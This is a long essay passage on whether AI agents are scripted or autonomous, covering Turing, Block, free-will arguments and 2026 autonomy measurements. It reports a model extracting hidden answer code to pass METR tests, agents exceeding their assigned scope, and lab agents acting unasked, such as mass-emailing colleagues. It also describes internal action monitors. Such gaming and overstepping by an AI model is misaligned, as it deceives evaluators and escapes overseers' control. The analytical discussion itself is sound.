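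Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in the paper that introduced his test of machine intelligence. He considered a variant of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had hurried his calculations of what they would do and got them wrong. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

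The obvious rejoinder is that such surprises show only the author's ignorance. A developer may be surprised that the gate guard's alarm bell rings all day, but the developer wrote the entry that causes it. Turing gives a good example, though he uses it to make another point. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to study its output and then predict the result for an untried number. The program was completely scripted, yet nobody watching it could have foreseen what it would do.

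Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, accepts the rejoinder and adds that an artist can break with accepted norms without surprising anyone, while someone who follows instructions to the letter can astonish an audience. A mother who can't predict what her toddler will do next doesn't necessarily think the toddler is original. For Delacroix, creative autonomy requires the ability to question and change the rules one has been given, whereas a pupil who has mastered long division has only operational autonomy. The guard who lets the girl in has broken a rule, but whether he questioned it depends on what happened inside the model.

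*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) replaces surprise with a stricter condition. Roughly, a machine passes if its designer can't account for how it produced its output. Surprise that came from the designer's hasty calculation would not be enough, because the designer could find the mistake. A language model comes much closer to passing, since its developers usually can't trace a particular answer through the weights. But the test still depends on what the designer knows. If engineers worked out next year how the model deals with wet passes, the guard would stop counting as original even though nothing about him had changed.

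Turing's other reply concerns learning. He estimated that sixty people, each working at his own speed of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write a program that could pass his test. He suggested instead programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also expected that the machine could learn to obey orders given in a language and would then need far fewer rewards. The gate guard's operator does something similar, giving orders in words to a model that somebody else has trained.

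The reply about learning answers the rejoinder better than the reply about surprise does. Turing knew the method his Manchester program used, but not its results. The developer of a language model knows how it was trained, but knows neither its results nor the method it uses to reach them. Lovelace assumed people would know that method.

Learning doesn't always remove the author's decisions, though. The developer who trained a guard with points set the guard's threshold for wet passes by choosing the rewards, and could have calculated it before training began.

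### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by typing. Its programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

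Block's machine replies sensibly to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun.

A developer could in principle build the gate guard in the same way. Suppose the guard can observe one of 100 things at each step and a visit to the gate lasts 20 steps. The table needs an entry for every possible series of observations. There are 100 after one step, 100 × 100 = 10,000 after two, and 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ after twenty. The shorter series add only about one per cent to this total. If a team had added a billion entries every second since the Big Bang, it would have about 4 × 10²⁶, far short of the 10⁴⁰ needed.

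Block's own machine would be far larger. He assumes roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write only one reply to each remark. If the two sides take turns, only the person's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, which still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Block accepts this because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

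Now suppose someone filled the guard's table by running the language model once on every possible series and recording what it did. For twenty steps, the two guards could then behave identically. No one at the gate could tell which guard looked up his answers and which worked them out. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a character is following a script, so we also need to know what produces the behaviour.

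*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his example. It argues that the evidence that the machine lacks intelligence is in how it uses language, not in its inner workings. Even if that is right about intelligence, the copied table would still be a table whose entries match the model's answers.

Block also compares his machine with a two-way radio. Both pass on someone else's intelligence, but the person on the other end of the radio hears the question before answering, while the programmers wrote the machine's answers before anyone asked. At the gate, the radio corresponds to a puppet and the machine's table to a script.

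Block denies that his reasoning implies that every machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence. If people gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

A language model can't be a table of this kind, because it is much too small. A model with a trillion weights would have to store 10²⁸ of the guard's entries in each weight. It has to work out its answers by some more compact method. But a compact method can still be a script. The utility system covers every degree of wetness with four short formulas, all written by the developer. Working out an answer doesn't prove intelligence either. Block describes another machine that imitates a philosopher by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body, and he thinks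 this machine isn't doing philosophy.

### Two meanings of "decided"

The argument about longer scripts depends on using "decided" in two ways.

| What "decided" means | Second premise | Third premise |
|---|---|---|
| Someone considered the case, or adopted a rule they could apply to it | False for much of what a configured agent does | True of ordinary scripts |
| Someone made the things that led to the outcome | True | False |

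The third premise is false under the second meaning because people often cause behaviour they haven't scripted. An editor who commissions an article about bridges chooses the writer, the subject and the length. The article wouldn't exist without the editor, but nobody would say the editor had scripted it.

Turing's paper distinguishes rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The rules the developer wrote for the scripted guard are also the laws that determine what he does. The operator's paragraph gives the instructed guard only rules of conduct. The laws of his behaviour are mostly in the weights, and no person wrote them.

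The argument succeeds for some of the guard's actions. If the operator has written "On market days, let musicians in without a pass" and a fiddler arrives on a market day, that rule plainly covers him. Calling the guard's response scripted would be only slightly misleading, because there is a small chance the guard will do something else.

### Goals that came from somebody else

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that someone else still set the agent's goals. The guard may work out for himself what to do about a wet pass, but somebody else gave him the gate to guard and his character. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about human beings in the debate over free will and determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

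In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder. In each, a man called Plum thinks the matter over and kills a woman called White for selfish reasons.

- In the first case, neuroscientists use radio signals to produce his reasoning from moment to moment.
- In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since.
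- In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to prevent it.
- In the fourth, nobody set out to shape him. He is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

In all four cases, Plum acts on his own desires and could have responded to better reasons. Many compatibilists, who believe people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, regard conditions like these as enough for responsibility. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either.

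Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves only one intervention. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state, assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and reasons well. According to the argument, the way Diana made him means that he is not free, and nobody else in that universe is free either, because their zygotes do not differ from his in any important way. Mele presents the argument without endorsing its conclusion.

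Michael McKenna replies to Pereboom by starting with the fourth case. It isn't obvious that the ordinary Plum in that case lacks responsibility, and if there is no important difference between neighbouring cases, it isn't obvious in the first case either. Other philosophers look for such a difference, suggesting for instance that a Plum whose every thought arrives by radio may not be an agent at all. Pereboom later revised the first case so that the neuroscientists intervene in Plum's reasoning only once. In response to Mele, John Martin Fischer imagines a couple who conceive a child in the usual way. If the child has the same zygote and the same life as Ernie, it is hard to see why Diana's intention thirty years earlier should affect whether Ernie is responsible.

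These arguments are about moral responsibility, which is not the same as being unscripted, but they fit the guards well. Plum resembles a puppet in the first case and a configured agent in the second. In the third, he was brought up badly. Anyone who says that the instructed guard is only following a script because other people gave him his goals has to explain why this doesn't also apply to the third Plum, and to everyone else whose upbringing shaped their goals.

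Ernie's case is also a problem for the third premise, even when "decided" has its stricter meaning. Diana considered his act and arranged for it, so she decided it in advance, yet Ernie still reaches it through his own reasoning. An operator knows far less than Diana and usually has no particular act in mind.

Upbringing and configuration differ in degree. Upbringing takes years and children argue with it, whereas an operator can replace the guard's whole character in a morning. Many parents also hope that their child will eventually choose her own goals, while the operator only wants the gate guarded. But some parents allow a child very little choice, and some operators tell an agent to find something useful to do.

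In earlier work, Mele argued that if brainwashers replaced a person's values overnight, she would not be autonomous, because they would have bypassed her ability to judge the new values. This argument separates brainwashing from a normal upbringing, but it doesn't clearly apply to the guard. He had no earlier values for the operator to override, unless we count those of the character that the model developer trained.

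If there is a difference in kind, it more probably lies in who receives the goals. A child has feelings and interests of her own before anyone teaches her anything. People dispute whether a language model has either, and tracing where its goals came from won't settle the question.

### Martela's claim about free will

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela claimed in 2025 that some agents built on language models already have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he requires goal-directed agency, genuine choices and control over one's actions. An agent meets these conditions if we need to assume them to explain what it does. He takes this idea of "functional" free will from Daniel Dennett and Christian List.

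Martela applies his theory to two agents, Voyager and Spitenik. Voyager plays the building game *Minecraft*, using a language model to propose tasks for itself and write programs that carry them out. Spitenik is an imaginary military drone with the abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. He finds that both meet his theory's three conditions. Since Spitenik doesn't exist, its behaviour can illustrate the theory but can't provide evidence for it.

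List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, describes a system that meets his conditions as having free will in a "pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense". On his account, functional free will doesn't require an exemption from cause and effect, so his conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds. It also doesn't matter whether the system is unpredictable or involves chance. A model that always gave its most likely answer could qualify as easily as one that drew its answers at random.

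One objection is that the test may be too broad. The guard with a planner lights the beacon after a robber has cut the bell rope. The simplest explanation is that he wanted to warn the town, had two ways left to do it and chose the easier one. That explanation refers to a goal, alternatives and control. Martela could reply that we don't need it, because we can read the planner's code. But then Voyager's free will would depend on our inability to read its model, and would disappear if engineers learned how. If he says instead that the explanation is necessary even for someone who can read everything, the guard seems to have free will too.

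Even if Martela is right about functional free will, an agent can have it while pursuing goals that other people chose. Voyager picks its own next task, but its makers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible. A real drone of Spitenik's type would get its mission from an army. Martela himself warns that developers pass on their own moral convictions to the systems they build.

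### "It was not in the instructions"

People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that an agent must have chosen to do something because its instructions don't mention it. The instructed guard seems to be acting independently when he grumbles about the cold, because the operator wrote nothing about his mood.

The argument leaves out everything besides the configuration that shapes an agent's behaviour. The model's training probably led the bystander to rescue Peter from the burning car, and Moltbook's add-on probably supplied the phrase "my human". An action might also result from something a traveller said, a private message from the operator, or chance.

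An operator can separate some of these influences by changing one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard sends for a doctor in 80 of 100 runs with the wounded girl. If the operator rewrites the guard's instructions in ten ways, none mentioning wounds or kindness, and the number stays near 80, the exact wording evidently matters little. The operator then gives the original instructions to another company's model, which sends for a doctor in only 35 runs. The instructions and the girl are the same, so the difference most likely comes from how the two companies trained their models. If the first model's number falls to 50 when the girl no longer begs for help, her words were also part of the cause. Saebo and colleagues compared programming agents in much the same way.

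Even a clear result would not prove that the guard made no choice. A nurse who stops at a road accident may do so because her parents taught her to help strangers, and we still say she chose to stop. Showing that a tendency came from training refutes the claim that the agent must have invented it, but doesn't show what the model did with that tendency when the girl arrived. It may have weighed her injury against the pass rule, for instance, or just continued a familiar kind of story.

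Asking the guard is unlikely to help. He might answer, "I couldn't leave a child out there to bleed," but the model would generate that sentence from the same training, and many characters in its training data have said something similar, whatever their reasons.

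## Where present agents stand between script and autonomy

The guard's own explanation is poor evidence of how independent he is. A record of who gave him his task, what woke him, who can edit his instructions and whether anyone sent him messages that day would be better evidence. The table answers the five questions for six kinds of system. It describes typical cases, since an operator can often change the answers by changing a setting.

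| System | Who picks each action? | Who sets the goal? | What starts the activity? | Who can change the instructions? | Does a person steer during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted gate guard | The developer's rules | The developer | An event in the game | The developer | No |
| Game character with generated speech only | The model picks the words, rules pick the rest | The developer | Usually a player | The developer | Only through conversation |
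| Fixed workflow that calls a model | Code sets the steps, the model fills some in | The programmer | A request or a timer | The programmer | Usually not |
| Coding agent | Mostly the model | The user | The user's request | The user, and the agent if it can edit its files | Often |
| Personal agent on a heartbeat | Mostly the model | The operator in general, the model in detail | A timer or a message | The operator, and often the agent | Sometimes |
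| Research agents inside AI companies | Mostly the model | Researchers, though agents give tasks to other agents | A researcher or another agent | Staff, and probably agents that brief other agents | Often |

In the first three systems, people decided nearly everything in advance. The talking character's model affects only what he says. The workflow's model has more influence because its label for a pass determines what happens next, but the programmer chose the possible outcomes. In the other three systems, the model picks most of the actions, so they differ mainly in where their tasks come from and how closely people watch them.

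### Long tasks that somebody else set

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the important decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

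Planning also includes the choice of approach, so Claude did not necessarily set the goal in the other 30 per cent of cases. If the mayor asks the guard to catch forged passes and the guard decides to compare the seals, that would probably count as the guard's planning decision, though the mayor set the task. The study also left out sessions that run without a user present, where Claude may well decide more.

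People often cite time horizons as evidence that agents are becoming autonomous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long people take to do a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimate was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest METR could measure without new tasks.

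These are hours of human work, and the model may need far less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives actual running times for turns in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand took longer than about 45 minutes.

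The length of a task also doesn't show who set it. Suppose the mayor tells the guard to copy out the town's tax register, which would take a clerk two days. When the guard has finished, he spends five minutes sweeping the gateway, which nobody asked him to do. Copying the register takes more ability, but the sweeping is better evidence that he sets goals. METR's staff provide every task in its tests, so even a time horizon of a month would not change the table's second column.

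A model can still surprise its testers in how it carries out a task. METR (2026) reports that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It was still trying to pass the test, but by means METR had ruled out. More generally, in tests in 2026, agents went beyond the scope people had assigned them.

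METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement, in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models did worst on the most open-ended task, which was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth testing is closer to choosing a goal than fixing a bug is, although METR had asked for the tests.

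### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time in their first 50 sessions, and more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Yet Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

A new mayor might want to see every doubtful pass. After a year, he might let the guard decide and step in when he notices a mistake. Anthropic interprets its figures as a similar change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

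Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most commonly, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user's answer steers the agent, but the model chose when to ask, so a high level of steering doesn't always mean the person is watching closely.

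Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The true figure is probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

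OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that its agents still require a lot of steering. But users don't always intervene because an agent needs help. When Anthropic sorted the reasons users interrupted Claude Code, corrections and missing technical context made up 32 per cent. Others interrupted because Claude was slow, because they had enough to carry on by themselves, or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. OpenAI's users may differ, but they probably made some of their interventions for similar reasons.

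### The agents that installed their own email

A personal agent on a heartbeat is the most likely of the six to do something nobody requested. Bau Lab reports that when its OpenClaw agents needed email, they installed and set up a program that connects to Proton Mail, began sending messages and wrote down the procedure for later, all without being told how.

That is a claim about means, and it leaves open whether a researcher had said "You'll need an email address" or the agents had decided that for themselves. According to the same account, when the email connection crashed, the agents repaired it at 3 a.m. "without being asked". This is a kind of initiative, since no person was there to start the repair. But the lab also lists maintenance among the purposes of a heartbeat, so the repair was arguably part of a standing job. Similarly, if the guard is told to look after the gate and oils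 its hinges at night, he has chosen the task and the time, but the operator had already asked for a gate that works.

An agent called Mira may have gone further. According to its introduction, it began by emailing everyone in the lab, before anyone told it to stop. Even in this case, somebody may have asked it to get to know the lab.

All of this comes from the lab, and its agents may have written some of it, because the lab lists "a website about itself" among the things they have built. A model describing its own history could easily make it sound more adventurous than it was.

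Large collections of agent actions contain other cases where nobody seems to be giving orders. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions for autonomy, from 1 for following explicit instructions to 10 for operating independently. Routine checks of a system's health during heartbeats scored 8.0, slightly above cryptocurrency trading at 7.7. But an ordinary program can check a server every half hour without a language model, so the high score probably reflects the timer and the absence of a person more than any difficult choice by the model.

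### Thirty thousand agents in one company

Agents now do much of the work inside AI companies. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Other agents had started some of those agents and must have given them their tasks. A step that one agent chooses as a means to its goal can therefore become another agent's goal. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

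Anthropic rates its own research on a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found that none of the research it measured reached AL5, where Claude would have to find a problem, devise a solution, and build, test and release it alone.

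About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, too many for people to watch directly. A program checks every action before it takes effect. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second program flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those cases reach a person. These checks limit what the agents can do, but they aren't steering in the sense used here, because no person is directing the agents.

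METR examined Anthropic's research from inside the company between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This supports the company's own rating, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

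OpenAI's more recent figures suggest rapid improvement. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' success rate has risen since March from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours. The report says that the agents complete these tasks independently, which may be too strong, because the successes in OpenAI's September figures included tasks in which someone had intervened. If more than half of the successes on the longer tasks still involved an intervention, agents completed fewer than 18 per cent of those tasks without one.

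The same report says the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models came mostly from people. Some researchers worked out solutions jointly with Codex, and one credited an agent with suggesting important ideas, though a person still decided to use them.

### One coding agent on three scales

Researchers have proposed several scales for comparing agents. Devin, for example, is a commercial coding agent that accepts a programming task, writes and runs code, and returns the result.

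*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, ranks agents by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the agent, and at level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work. A level 3 agent takes the lead but consults the user. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent involves them only when it gets stuck, reaches a risky step or needs permission. At level 5 the user can only observe and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues put Devin at level 4.

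They also ask how to prevent meaningless approvals. If the guard refers every doubtful pass to the mayor and the mayor approves each one without checking it, the mayor is in practice an observer rather than an approver.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how far the model controls the running of the program. A workflow in which a model only picks between two written branches would rank low. Fully autonomous agents, which they define as able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", rank highest. They argue that nobody should build these agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. Devin writes and runs its own code, so it belongs at or just below the top, depending on how tightly its operator restricts what the code may do.

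*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent along four dimensions rather than assigning it a single level: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. Devin would score fairly high for goal complexity, since it breaks a large task into parts. Its generality is more limited because it is built for software work. Its efficacy depends on what its operator has connected it to, and might be slight on a test machine but considerable on a bank's live systems.

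The three schemes differ most clearly when the set-up around the model changes. If the model behind Devin ran in an editor where the user planned each step with it and could take over at any time, it would drop to level 2 in Feng's scheme. Its place in Mitchell's ranking would barely change as long as it still wrote and ran the code, although Mitchell and colleagues would welcome the extra human control. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, its autonomy would fall, but the complexity of the goals it can handle would stay the same.

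The gate's workflow can label passes all night without a user, so it needs as little human involvement as a level 5 agent. But the model in it controls almost nothing, and Feng and colleagues would probably not call the workflow an agent.

"Fully autonomous" can describe different systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng's levels to sort agents by risk, explains level 5 as "full autonomy". *Defining AI Agents* describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues already list examples at level 5. These include the *Minecraft* agent Voyager, even though its makers set its overall goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure of goal complexity doesn't show who chose the goal either, because a person can assign a very complex one.

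### The sceptic, the believer and the second column

A sceptic can find a person in every row of the table's second column. The guard's developer wanted a guarded gate, the user of the coding agent wanted a bug fixed, and the researchers at OpenAI chose what to investigate. People also intervene in much of the longer work. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents do far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on METR's tests imply. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that in a November test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best agent completed only 12 per cent of realistic professional tasks with an eight-hour limit, and no model completed any of the legal tasks.

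The low scores on legal tasks are a good reason not to let an agent handle a contract unsupervised, but they don't show that it was following a script. An agent that fails still chose its own steps. SemiAnalysis also thinks safety filters held back some of the leading models, so the scores don't measure ability alone.

The case for calling present agents autonomous starts with the first column, where a model's choices replace a developer's rules. The trend also supports it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Supporters of this view can also argue that having goals set by humans doesn't make an agent scripted, since most employees work on projects that somebody else chose and aren't considered scripted.

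The believer is right about the first column, and the comparison with employees is partly fair. But an employee can turn down a project or leave to start a rival company, and none of these measurements shows an agent doing anything comparable. They show agents succeeding more often and needing less help. If both trends continued for years, agents might complete every task people gave them without help, and the second column would still be the same.

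The personal agent is a harder case for the sceptic, because its operator may have asked only for help. Either a person or the agent then has to decide that helping includes setting up an email account. The messages that Bau Lab's agents received in the days before they set one up would show whether a person had already made that decision.
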